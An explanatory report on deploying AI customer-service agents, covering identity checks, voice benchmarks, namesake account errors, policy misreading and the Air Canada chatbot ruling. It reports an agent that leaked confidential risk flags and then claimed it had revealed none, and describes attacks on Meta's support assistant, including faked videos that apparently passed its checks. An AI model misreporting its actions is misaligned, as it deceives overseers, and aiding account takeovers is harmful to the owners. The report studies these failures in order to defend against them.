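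Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy, meaning that a program uses its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the original case, from 1988, a user without access to a protected billing file asked a compiler (a program that translates code) to write to it. The compiler had access, so it did. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) argues that agents built on language models are especially prone to this. A sentence typed into a chat lacks the sender's identity, which a direct request between programs normally carries.

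Both sides agree that software should have checked the address and did not. The planned repair supports Meta's explanation, since it addresses the missing check and leaves the model unchanged. An ordinary web form with the same fault would have let attackers take the same accounts. According to published descriptions, the attackers made a plain request and the system allowed it. That doesn't match "prompt injection", meaning text crafted to make a model depart from its instructions, which is what some experts interviewed by Reuters called the attack. Those experts, like Westnedge, were speaking before Meta had published its explanation.

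Meta's account does not explain why one missing check did so much damage. The assistant could start a password reset for a stranger, and the company took about six weeks to notice that strangers were exploiting this. Stack Overflow points out that an alert could have ended the attack much sooner, because the same privileged action kept occurring on unrelated accounts. The system may also have had a second weakness. In some cases it demanded extra proof, and attackers apparently passed that check with faked videos of their targets, made from Instagram pictures, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026). Meta's letter does not mention such videos. Most likely, the bug let the attackers in, and the damage was so great because Meta had given the assistant this authority with few safeguards.

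In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security writer Schneier (2026) expects that Meta has blocked this particular tactic, but that there are many others which nobody can block as a class. He considers chatbots too untrustworthy for this job. This is a strong argument against letting a model decide who owns an account, but a much weaker one against letting a chatbot explain the recovery process while other software makes the decision, because an attacker would then gain nothing by persuading the chatbot.

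Stack Overflow also claims that a human support worker would have stopped the attack. That is plausible for the White House account but less so for an ordinary user's, since impostors have long fooled human representatives too.

### What software should decide

The login system, not the model, should supply the customer's identity in a tool call. The model can fill in the date of the leak, the cause and the amount, while the login system attaches the signed-in customer's number. The tool then compares that number with the owner of the insurance policy and rejects the call if they differ, so nothing written in the chat can change the result. Stack Overflow shows two short versions of a function that adds a recovery address. The unsafe version takes only an account and a new address, while the safe one also takes the requester's verified identity and stops if that person does not own the account.

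On the phone there is usually no login, so the agent has to ask the caller for identifying details and pass them to a separate tool. The tool compares them with the record and returns only "match" or "no match". The model has no access to the correct answers, so it can't reveal them or accept one that is nearly right. After too many failed attempts, the tool locks the account against further guesses. Once the caller has passed, the software marks the call as verified, and the other tools check that mark instead of the transcript.

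Verifying a customer's identity once should not authorise every action on her account. Stack Overflow recommends narrow permissions that expire quickly, so that permission to summarise a customer's open support requests does not also allow a refund of her last order. Payments, deletions and account recovery should require approval from a human representative or under a fixed rule. Asking the model to confirm that it has checked is not a safeguard, because it can generate that confirmation without having checked. The company should also record who requested each action, in which session and in what words, so that it can trace and reverse any damage.

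For the water-damage claim, the insurer might set three levels of verification. A caller who gives the right personal details can report a leak. A caller who also reads back a code sent to the number on file can hear the details of the policy and the claim. To change the bank account for the payment, the caller must also log in, and the insurer notifies her at her old address and waits a few days before paying.

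The model can still help by finding out which method the customer can use, explaining why a check is necessary and flagging anything that seems odd. A company can reasonably require an extra check when the model flags something, but it should never skip a check because the model is confident about who the customer is.

### Misheard names and email addresses

Even if software compares a caller's details perfectly, an honest caller can fail verification because the agent misheard her name. Voice tests by Ray and colleagues show how often such errors occur in three systems, from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A speech program read the simulated customer's lines aloud in one of seven voices, including each "um" and "uh".

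In the clean condition, callers had American accents and a quiet line. In the realistic condition, they had a variety of accents, traffic or chatter in the background, and a connection that dropped parts of words. They also coughed, interrupted and spoke to other people in the room. Mishearing accounts for only part of the gap between text and voice. In text, GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, completed 85 percent of the tasks. GPT-4.1, which does not, completed 54 percent, barely more than the 51 percent that the best voice system completed with clean audio.

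Two people examined 91 failed calls on tasks that agents had completed in text or with clean audio. The agent caused 77 of the failures and the simulated caller caused the rest. Authentication was the main bottleneck. The researchers had told the agents to ask for names and email addresses letter by letter, and to ask again if the check failed, but agents still got the spelling wrong and then could not complete the rest of the task. Some stopped responding after several failed attempts. Of the 77 failures agents caused, 26 were transcription errors and 29 were reasoning errors, so better transcription alone would not fix these agents.

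Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately on the 114 retail tasks.

| Retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With everything combined | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents did the most harm on average, but the effect varied widely by supplier. xAI's system lost 18 points, OpenAI's lost 11 and Google's lost 1. The accents came from synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues call these results indicative rather than definitive. The xAI system also did better with every difficulty combined than with accents alone, probably because of chance or a quirk of the set-up. An 18-point drop should still worry an insurer. If its agent mishears callers with certain accents, those customers will fail the identity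 check more often than others, and the average failure rate won't show the difference.

Newer voice systems do better on the same test. In spring 2026, the best score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured was 52 percent, for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. By September, the firm's own leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, appeared to put Phonic 1 at 80 percent and Grok Voice 3.0 at 72. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored only 31 percent on its quickest setting, so a buyer can't assume that every recent model is good enough. Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. Sierra reported 67 percent in April, well above the 52 percent that Artificial Analysis found that spring.

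In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a harder test that includes newer systems such as Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live, agents completed between 17 and 45 percent of simulated calls. Street noise did not hurt performance, but background speech did. Completion averaged 39 percent with clean audio, 27 percent with café chatter and 9 percent with a television on. Agents mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it, or cut off their own replies. Some of these failures occurred because the testers had not turned on noise reduction for every system. An agent that confuses a television with the customer also cannot reliably tell who gave it a date of birth.

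Capturing personal details is hard even when the agent has little else to do. In the stress tests in *τ-Elicitation* (2026), voice agents got 47 percent of phone numbers, 30 percent of people's names and 8 percent of email addresses right in all three of three attempts. The chance of at least one error grows when a company asks for several items.

Among systems that turn speech into text before a language model sees it, *EVA-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 between transcribing names, codes and similar items correctly and completing tasks. Systems that correctly transcribed less than 70 percent of these items completed 37 percent of tasks, compared with 60 percent for the others. This doesn't prove that mishearing caused the failures, because better-built systems may simply be better at both. However, call logs also suggest that mishearing causes failures. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges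 for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), telecom customers gave their phone number in exactly the format the agent had requested, but the agent misheard them, asked again and eventually transferred many of them to a person. Spelling out a name did not always help either.

There are several ways around the problem. In one set-up in *τ-Elicitation*, software validated each item as it arrived, and the agent asked again when the software found an error. This set-up completed 82 percent of its tasks on a single attempt. An insurer can also avoid spelling by letting callers type a policy number on the keypad or by texting a link to the number on file. Reading details back to the caller helps with ordinary words but is less reliable for codes. As *EVA-Bench* notes, speech systems also mispronounce or drop characters when they talk, and a caller hearing a confirmation code for the first time cannot tell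 if it is wrong.

### Cloned voices and callers that are AI agents

Software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording, and many people have posted such recordings of themselves online. A voice match alone is therefore weak evidence of identity and should not be enough to give someone access to an account. It can still strengthen a check that requires a code or a login, since a thief then needs both. The faked videos that Malwarebytes describes suggest the same caution about faces, particularly when the customer's pictures are on the account that the thief wants to enter.

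A customer may also have her own AI agent make the call. The agent can pass most of the usual checks. She has given it her date of birth, and it can read a verification code if it has access to her messages. Passing these checks therefore shows that the agent has her information, but not that she wants her bank details changed today.

When a son calls on behalf of his elderly mother, insurers already ask for evidence that she has appointed him and limit what he can do. A customer can similarly authorize a program by logging in and granting a permission that names the program, lists the actions it may request and expires on a set date. The insurer's software can then attach both the customer's and the program's identities to each tool call. It might let the program check the status of a water-damage claim, but message the customer to approve the change herself before it redirects the payment.

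Refusing every synthetic voice would shut out people who speak through a device because of a disability and would do little to stop attackers with good cloning software, although it would be simpler. Limits on failed attempts are more useful, provided they apply to the account under attack as well as the calling number, because a thief with an AI agent can place thousands of calls from different numbers at little cost.

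Existing tests barely measure how well service agents check whether a customer has authorised a program to act for her. The callers in the tests by Ray and colleagues are programs with synthetic voices, but the scoring treats each one as the customer, so no task depends on whether the program is authorised.

### Wrongly refused customers and wrongly admitted impostors

A stricter identity check stops more impostors but also turns away more honest customers, who are far more numerous. Suppose an insurer takes a million calls a year, 1,000 of them from impostors. It can ask callers for two personal details or send a code to the phone number on file. The failure rates in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is the same with real ones.

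| | Two personal details | Code to the number on file |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers refused, of 999,000 | 19,980 (2%) | 59,940 (6%) |
| Impostors admitted, of 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 20 (2%) |

Requiring every caller to use the code would stop 280 more impostors but refuse 39,960 more honest customers, or about 143 for each additional impostor stopped. If each wrong refusal costs 15 dollars of a human representative's time, the insurer would pay roughly 600,000 dollars a year, or 2,140 dollars for each of those impostors. That expense is worthwhile if the impostor would otherwise redirect an 8,200-dollar payment, but not if the impostor would only learn a claims office's opening hours.

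The insurer can refuse far fewer honest customers by asking for the code only when a caller requests something sensitive. Suppose 50,000 of the million calls involve a change of address, a change of bank details or a payment, and that all 1,000 impostors are among them. The code still stops the extra 280 impostors, but the insurer refuses only 1,960 more honest customers, seven for each extra impostor stopped. The cost per extra impostor stopped falls to 105 dollars. In practice some impostors only want information, such as a customer's new address, so the insurer has to treat those requests as sensitive too.

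When the insurer checks the two personal details, it turns away 20,680 callers, of whom only 700 are impostors. An agent that accused them all of fraud would be wrong about 97% of the time. An agent should offer callers who fail the check another way to verify their identity, and then a human representative who can use a method that the agent can't.

Mishearing can outweigh all of this. If the insurer asks for three spoken details and the agent hears each correctly 95 percent of the time, about 142,000 honest callers fail at the first attempt, assuming the errors are independent. On the same assumption, allowing a second try at each detail would cut this to about 7,500, but the assumption fails for a caller whose accent the agent consistently mishears. Extra tries also give an impostor more guesses. To know whom it is refusing, an insurer has to count refusals separately by language and accent,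 and check how many of the refused callers later proved genuine.

Refusing people is not always safe. Someone whose account has been stolen needs to get back in quickly, and a very strict recovery process helps the thief keep it. Meta's assistant was meant to help such people. If a company responds to the Instagram takeovers by closing every recovery route, customers whose accounts are stolen will have no way to get them back.

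### What a verified customer may hear

A customer who has proved her identity is entitled to her own information, but a company's records also contain information she should not see. An insurer's file might hold a fraud score, notes for staff or a plumber's confidential price list. Baek and colleagues, at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, tested whether agents withhold such information during routine work, with no attacker involved.

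The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 tasks, including a refund, a delayed delivery and a technical-support request. Each institute built its own version of the test environment and ran every task ten times with each model. A separate language model graded correctness and safety against lists of yes-or-no criteria. A run counted as fully safe only if it met every safety criterion that applied.

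In the delivery task, a pushy customer asked which company supplied his laptop and what it charged, both of which were confidential under the shop's rules. In Singapore's environment, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in every run, but neither had a fully safe run. The third was safe in every run but slightly less accurate on the task. A company that looked only at task completion would have chosen one of the two models that leaked confidential information.

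The refund task shows that an agent can leak confidential information even after noting the rule against it. The customer had passed the identity check, but her profile carried a "critical" risk level and notes about earlier refunds. In one run, the agent wrote in its private reasoning that it must not share these flags and should refer the case to a supervisor. It asked the customer for the supervisor's email address, which she didn't have. It then sent her a message that began with a polite explanation and then listed the risk level, the watchlist status and the notes. Afterwards it reported that it had told her about the review without revealing any flags.

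Between 15 and 58 percent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the institute and the set of tasks. These figures are rough, because the two institutes got noticeably different scores on the same tasks and the language model that graded the runs also played the customers. The researchers checked a tenth of the runs by hand. They deliberately let the agent see everything in the database, so that it had to decide for itself what to pass on.

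A company doesn't have to give its agent that decision. The insurer's software can withhold the fraud score and return only "a claims handler must review this case", which is all the agent needs to know to tell the customer what happens next.

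## Finding the right customer's record

Suppose the woman with the burst pipe shares her name and zip code with another of the insurer's customers. She gives both truthfully, the agent searches with them, and the company's software returns the first record that matches. If the other customer's record comes first in the database, the agent opens it, explains that customer's terms and files the kitchen claim on that customer's policy, which shows the name the woman gave.

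Authentication doesn't prevent an agent from opening a namesake's account if it relies on the same search the agent uses to find the account. In τ-bench's shop, Yao and colleagues instruct the agent to authenticate customers by finding their account by email address or by name and zip code. If that search returns a namesake's account, the agent treats the customer as its verified owner.

As long as the database keeps its records in the same order, the woman's calls will always lead to the wrong file, while the other customer with the same name never has this problem.

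### Searches that list, count or omit a match

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, measured how much agents' behaviour depends on the way a search reports a second matching record. They wrote 16 requests, such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", and gave each agent tools to search, open records and make one irreversible change. The agent's standing instructions were a single sentence describing its role. When two records fitted the request equally well, the agent should have asked which one the user meant.

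Thirty-six earlier agents from many vendors ran 80 times in each condition. Three of the newest models available in October 2026 ran in only some of the conditions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent made the change without asking.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
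| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents stopped only when they were shown the other record. When the search gave only a count of matching records, 23 of the 36 agents went ahead in more than half of their runs, compared with 6 when it listed both records. The agents had generally interpreted the count correctly. When asked separately how many records matched, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite answered "two" 96 percent of the time, yet it went ahead in 80 percent of runs.

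Agents could find the other record with one more search. Earlier agents that opened it went ahead in 8 percent of runs, and those that didn't went ahead in 74 percent. Careful agents may be more likely to open it, so this difference alone doesn't prove much. But the same pattern appeared within a single model. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the other record rose from 8 to 95 percent, and the share in which it went ahead fell from 95 to 3 percent. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) reports a similar habit in one company's logs, where coding agents never asked for the rest of a cut-off result, although this did not hold in two other sets of logs.

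When the newest models saw a count, they always opened the other record and then never went ahead. This is a large improvement, but it depends on the search results showing some sign of the other record. Without that sign, the models went ahead about as often as when only one record existed. The tool's description gave them no reason to think the list was incomplete, so this was hardly careless.

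Making the change reversible did not help much. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a reversible version, some that had held back before went ahead more often. Of the 12 agents that went ahead after seeing a count, 11 mentioned the other record to the user in at most half of those runs, and a user who isn't told about it has no reason to ask for a reversal.

### Why an instruction cannot replace missing evidence

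Telling an insurer's agent, "If more than one customer matches, ask which one is calling," would not help it tell when to ask, because its search returns one record whether or not another customer shares the woman's name. Any effect the instruction has will be the same in both cases. An agent that goes ahead for 95 of every 100 callers with unique names will also go ahead for 95 of every 100 who share a name with another customer.

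Zhao and colleagues prove mathematically that a stricter instruction can lower both numbers only by making the agent question everyone. The proof also applies to adding a second model to check the agent's work, unless that model can read something the agent could not.

The proof assumes that the two cases look the same to the agent, which is not always true. If the woman mentions her upstairs bathroom and the policy covers a ground-floor flat, an attentive agent may notice the mismatch, but an insurer can't count on such clues.

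Experiments by Zhao and colleagues support this argument. They told agents to ask whenever a description fitted more than one record. When the search gave a count, the earlier agents went ahead without asking in 9 percent of runs, down from 54 percent without the instruction. When the search returned only the first match, the instruction made 23 of the 36 agents much more hesitant even if only one record matched, and no agent's rate of going ahead differed by more than 9 percentage points between one matching record and two. The note that other records may match also made the newest models too hesitant. It appeared whether or not another record matched, and when none did, these models went ahead in only 4 to 13 percent of runs.

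### A namesake in the online shop

τ-bench's shop has a search that returns only the first customer with a given name and zip code. No two of its 500 customers share both, so ordinary scores on the test can't reveal the problem. Zhao and colleagues added a namesake to 87 retail tasks in which the customer knows her zip code but not her email address. The namesake had her own street, email address, payment methods and orders. Thirteen earlier agents attempted every task with a simulated customer.

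When the namesake came first in the database, the agents wrote to the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. In one, the agent said "I found your account, Yara" and cancelled the other Yara's order. In about nine conversations in ten, the agent leaked the namesake's data, meaning it gave the customer an order number, email address or other full value found only in the namesake's records. When the namesake came second, the same agents with the same search never wrote to the wrong account or leaked the namesake's data.

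In the 40 tasks they attempted, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong customer's account 11 times and GPT-6.1 sol did so 7 times, or about once in every five conversations overall. More reasoning did not solve the problem, as gpt-oss-120b made the same mistake 17 to 20 times in 87 conversations at every effort setting. An insurer's agent might do worse. In the shop, the other customer with the same name had none of the orders being asked about, which gave the agent a chance to notice its mistake. A new insurance claim needs only a policy to attach it to, so the wrong customer's record may not give the agent that chance.

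Agents sometimes questioned whether they had the right account and then changed it anyway. Zhao and colleagues examined 14 of these changes by the two newest models, some from runs where the search result included a note. In none of the 14 had the customer's answer identified the right account. In ten, the reply fit both customers, and in the other four the customer told the agent to carry on. A question such as "Are you Yara Muller, in this zip code?" doesn't help because both women would truthfully say yes.

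### Four ways to search for a customer

Zhao and colleagues then compared four searches, using a simulated customer who would give her street address if asked. These are the results for the 13 earlier agents when the namesake came first.

| Search | Wrong-account writes | Leaks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 26% | 92% | 12% |
| Returns every match | 7% | 38% | 50% |
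| Returns every match with part of the address masked | 2% | 13% | 63% |
| Returns nothing until the street matches | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| No namesake, for comparison | – | – | 66% |

Having the search return every matching customer prevented most changes to the wrong account, but agents often read both customers' profiles to tell them apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. With this search, the two newest models changed no wrong accounts and leaked nothing, but they completed only 36 of 80 tasks, compared with 67 of 80 when no other customer had the same name.

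The masked search hid part of each house number but left the street name visible, as in "7** Park Avenue". To find out which account was the customer's, agents read her the choices. They named the namesake's street in about two thirds of the conversations where the researchers could check for this. Models differed widely. GPT-6.1 sol named the namesake's street in 31 of 37 conversations, and Claude Opus 5.5 in only one. The leak figures in the table do not include these disclosures, which came from the agent's question instead of the profile. Reading out the choices also gives an impostor who knows only a name and zip code a short list of streets to choose from.

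With the street check, the company's server compares the streets. If two customers match, the tool returns an error that a street address is required, without giving any names, account numbers or streets. The agent asks an open question, "What is your street address?", and passes the answer to the tool. The tool returns an account only if the street belongs to exactly one of the matching customers. The agent never receives the namesake's record, so it can't leak that customer's details or change the wrong account.

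The zeros in the table therefore follow from the design, provided the customer tells the truth. The experiment's main finding is that completion with the check stayed level with the runs that had no namesake, and no agent fell more than 6 points below its normal rate. The check applies only to customers who have a namesake, and those who know their street can answer easily.

Checks on the agent's choice of record can prevent errors, but they can also stop it from finishing many tasks. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when there were several people of that name. Agents that had to act without asking always picked the right tool but used it on the wrong person, document or event in about a quarter of runs. Two kinds of check, which made the agent stop unless it could justify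 its choice, eliminated these errors but cut the share of tasks completed from about 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 26 percent with the other. Only about 8 percent of the tasks were impossible to settle without asking, so the checks mostly stopped work that the agent could have finished. No simulated user answered the agent's questions, though, so the drop might be smaller on a real call.

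### Limits of the street check

Zhao and colleagues tested the street check only with truthful customers who knew the street on file. A customer who has moved may give her new address and get no match. A father and son who share a name and address need another detail, such as a date of birth, to tell them apart. The check also combines two changes, telling the agent what to ask for and withholding the records until the agent has an answer. Returning every match with an instruction to ask for the street might work nearly as well, but nobody has tested that.

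The check does not replace authentication, since the woman's neighbours also know her name and street.

The numbers also depend on the simulated customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates on τ-bench's retail tasks vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which model plays the customer. When Zhao and colleagues had a different model play the customer for five of the agents, those agents still changed the wrong account without questioning it in 10 to 15 percent of conversations, but never when the search returned every match.

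### How common the fault is

Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 published search tools that agents can use and found only four that clearly have this fault, returning just the first of several records that share a name or similar detail. Two of the four were the shop searches in τ-bench and its successor. A milder fault was much more common. Among non-benchmark tools that limit the number of results, 40 percent gave no sign that more existed. In most of these cases, the underlying service had reported that there were more results, but the tool built for the agent dropped that information. Nearly all of these tools return ten or more results, so two customers with the same name would both appear. The researchers chose the tools by hand, and an insurer's private software may be better or worse.

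Health services have long had to tell patients with the same name apart. Lookup by patient number is the preferred method in HL7 Europe's *EU Health Data API*, a standard for exchanging patient records. When there is no number, the standard recommends that the server do the matching and return only high-confidence results. The record system described in Medicus' *Patients* returns a patient's identifier only when exactly one record matches.

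An insurer can do the same for callers who have not logged in. The agent can ask the woman for her policy number. If she doesn't have it, the search should return a record only if exactly one customer matches.

If a customer has insured two houses, the tool should list both of her policies. This doesn't reveal anyone else's data, and the newest models always stopped to ask when they could see two matching records. Earlier agents went ahead without asking in a fifth of runs, so the software can also require the address of the damaged house before it opens the claim.

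## Stating insurance terms and company rules correctly

Once the agent has opened the right policy, it has to tell the woman what her insurance will pay. In the example so far, she has a loss of 9,200 dollars, pays the first 1,000 herself (the deductible) and is due 8,200. Suppose her policy also limits payments for water damage to 5,000 dollars. If the deductible comes off the loss first, the limit cuts the payment from 8,200 dollars to 5,000. If the deductible comes off the limit, she gets 4,000. Insurers write policies both ways, so the right figure depends on the wording of hers.

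An agent that applies a policy's deductible and limit in the wrong order will still calculate the right payment for any loss up to the limit, so tests that use only small losses will miss the mistake. With a 1,000 dollar deductible and a 5,000 dollar limit, for example, both orders pay 3,000 dollars on a 4,000 dollar loss. Above 5,000 dollars the payments start to differ, and the gap grows to 1,000 dollars for losses of 6,000 or more.

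### Four causes of a wrong answer

Wrong answers about terms have four common causes, and a company can usually tell them apart if it stores the agent's search results with the conversation.

| Cause | What the agent tells the woman | What the transcript and search log show |
|---|---|---|
| It did not find the document | "Your policy has no limit for water damage" | No search returned the page with the limit |
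| It misread the document | "Your policy doesn't cover burst pipes" | The page came back, and it excludes only slow leaks |
| It combined clauses wrongly | "You would get 4,000 dollars", when her wording gives 5,000 | The agent states the limit and the deductible correctly, then subtracts in the wrong order |
| It invented the answer | "You had to report the leak within 48 hours" | No company document contains such a deadline |

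The customer sees only the middle column, where all four answers sound equally confident. The causes can also overlap. For example, an agent may make up a deadline because its search found nothing about deadlines, and a better search tool might have prevented this.

### Finding the right documents

The invented bank in *τ-Knowledge* has 698 documents covering 21 product categories. Agents attempt 97 tasks, such as disputing a payment or replacing a card, and a task requires about 19 documents and 10 tool calls on average. The documents contain the only mention of 51 of the bank's tools, so an agent can't use one of those tools unless it finds the right page.

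In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent used GPT-5.2 and completed 25.5 percent of tasks on a single attempt. The best pass^4 score, which requires success on all four attempts, was 13.4 percent.

Poor search explains only part of this. When agents had exactly the documents each task required, the best score was 39.7 percent, from Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 24.7 percent when that model used its best search method. Having the right documents therefore recovered only 15 of the 75 percentage points the model had lost, and most of its failures came from how it used the text. Models did worse when given all 698 documents at once than when they searched, with a top score of about 12 percent.

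The choice of search words also made a large difference. With the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57 percent of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off found 28 percent.

The researchers used language models to sort the failures by cause, so the shares are approximate. About 23 percent involved inefficient searches or unfounded assumptions. For example, when asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and never looked at the other accounts. Another 14.5 percent involved products that affect each other. Some agents recommended a savings account together with a credit card that raised the account's interest rate, although a different savings account paid more without the card. In about 5 percent, the agent did things in the wrong order, such as opening a dispute before requesting a higher credit limit,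 even though the bank refuses limit increases while a dispute is pending.

Scores have since doubled. In a later update to *τ-Knowledge*, Sierra reported 37.4 percent for GPT-5.5, with a pass^4 of 20.6 percent. GPT-5.5 searched about half as often as GPT-5.2 but more precisely, and it searched again when the customer brought up something new. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5.

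The best agents therefore fail about half of these tasks. End-state scoring checks the bank's records rather than the agent's explanations, so this failure rate doesn't measure how often agents misstate the bank's terms.

### Reading an insurance policy

Few published tests use real policy wording, and most of the texts are short, simplified or invented. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) asked seven models about nine claims under a simplified version of a hospital policy from the insurer Chubb. The insurance task in *LegalBench* (2023) uses clauses about a sentence long, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compares models with people on invented clauses. Two larger tests are in Chinese. *InsQABench* (2025) includes questions about policy clauses. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025) has 14,430 questions on insurance work and lists reasoning about decisions among the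 models' main weaknesses. An insurer can't use any of these tests to predict how often an agent will misstate the insurer's home policy.

One typical mistake is to treat a missing clause as a refusal. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT whether a customer could borrow against a life insurance contract that had no clause about loans. The correct label was "not applicable", but all three models answered that the contract prohibited the loan. A customer who is told that the policy excludes loans will probably give up, but might ask somebody else if told that the policy doesn't mention them.

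*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests models on whole claims, using 3,780 synthetic case files for car, property and health insurance based on real claim materials and rules. Six models decided whether each claim was payable and, if so, how much the insurer owed. They correctly decided whether a claim was payable in 74 to 80 percent of cases, and got both that decision and the amount right in 48 to 73 percent.

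Claims experts who worked through a tenth of the case families got about 97 percent of decisions and 96 percent of amounts right. The experts had some advantage over the models because they could consult the individual rules and the calculation rules, while the models made their payout decisions without the text of the individual rules.

Small errors add up over a claim. GPT-5.6 Sol judged individual rules correctly 95.5 percent of the time, but it got every rule right in only 37 percent of cases. A case has about 23 rules on average, so if errors were independent, we would expect it to get every rule right in about 35 percent of cases (0.955^23). Some rules were much harder than others. In property claims, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong 44 percent of the time about whether the policy excluded an expense, which a customer with water damage would need to know.

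Models also failed to reverse their judgment in 29 to 40 percent of cases where they had first judged eligibility, cause or cover correctly but a changed fact should have reversed the answer. They received each version of the facts as a separate file, so the test doesn't show what happens when a caller corrects herself halfway through a conversation.

Exceptions to exceptions are another source of error. A home policy might exclude slow leaks but cover those hidden inside a wall, unless the owner already knew about the leak. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with this structure in *Confidently Wrong*, including an invented construction insurance policy modelled on clauses from the London market. In the first round, in March 2026, every error they observed went against the applicant or customer, such as denying a valid claim.

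Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7 of 68 cases under invented rules for certifying spacecraft. When the researchers reran each of those seven cases ten times, it got all 70 answers wrong. By April most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. A company that tests its agent only once may therefore be relying on results for a model that has since changed, and the next change could make the agent worse.

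### Several rules in one answer

Company rules cause similar trouble when the reply to one question has to follow several of them. Suppose the woman asks, "Am I covered, and how much will I get?" One rule lets the agent explain her terms, another forbids it from promising payment, and a third requires it to ask when the leak began before discussing cover.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, wrote 900 questions for 30 invented companies, each requiring more than one rule to be applied together. Nine models gave wrong answers 33.1 percent of the time, and their individual error rates ranged from 16 percent for GPT-5.5 to 49 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five of the models also answered simpler questions that involved only one of the rules, and were wrong 2.4 to 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.9 to 49.3 percent when they had to apply the rules together.

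These errors are too frequent to be an accumulation of separate slips, unlike those in *InsClaimBench*. Nearly all of the questions involved two or three rules, and a 4 percent error rate on each of three rules would make only about 12 percent of replies wrong. Combining rules must therefore cause additional errors. Typically, the model either disclosed forbidden information along with the permitted information or withheld both. The agent did worst on questions that encouraged it to answer before checking a required condition, where 55 percent of its replies were wrong.

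Customers' ordinary questions are easier than the ones Liu and colleagues designed to provoke errors. When they had a model write questions from the same rules without trying to provoke errors, the error rate was only 4 to 11 percent. But 47.6 percent of 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots involved more than one rule, and the chatbots made errors in these about three times as often as in the rest.

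The researchers also put 30 of their difficult questions to each of the city government chatbots in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and 44 of the 90 answers were wrong. The LLM judge missed 30 percent of the errors that people found in a sample and seldom marked a correct answer as wrong, so the true error rates are probably higher.

### Rules with more than one reading

Some rules have no single correct reading. If a shop accepts returns "in unused condition", a customer who tried on a pair of shoes indoors may or may not qualify. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around unclear clauses in Amazon's public return rules, each combined with ten customer personalities. Four models handled all 400 cases, and each case could end in one of seven ways, including a full refund, a gift card and a refusal.

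All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2 percent of cases, and in 13.3 percent they reached four different ones. When the researchers repeated some cases, two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 70 percent of the time, and two runs of gpt-oss-120b agreed 29 percent of the time. People also disagreed about which outcomes the rules allowed, so different outcomes aren't necessarily mistakes. They are still unfair to customers, because two people with the same worn shoes and receipt can get different answers from the same shop.

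Agents told to be very helpful refused fewer refunds than agents told to be direct. A company that changes its agent's tone should therefore check whether its refund rate has changed.

An agent may interpret words like "sudden" in a home insurance policy differently from one run to the next. If a pipe dripped for two days and then burst, the agent might call the damage sudden in one run and a slow leak in another.

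### Who is responsible for a false answer

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for a reduced bereavement fare on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay.

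In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it couldn't be liable for what the chatbot told customers. It held that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether on a page or from a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

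The ruling is clear but narrow. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online body for claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow its rulings. The tribunal also left open whether a company can protect itself with a disclaimer, because Air Canada relied on its contract terms without submitting them as evidence. The airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked either, so the ruling doesn't show whether the chatbot misread a document, repeated an old one or invented the 90 days.

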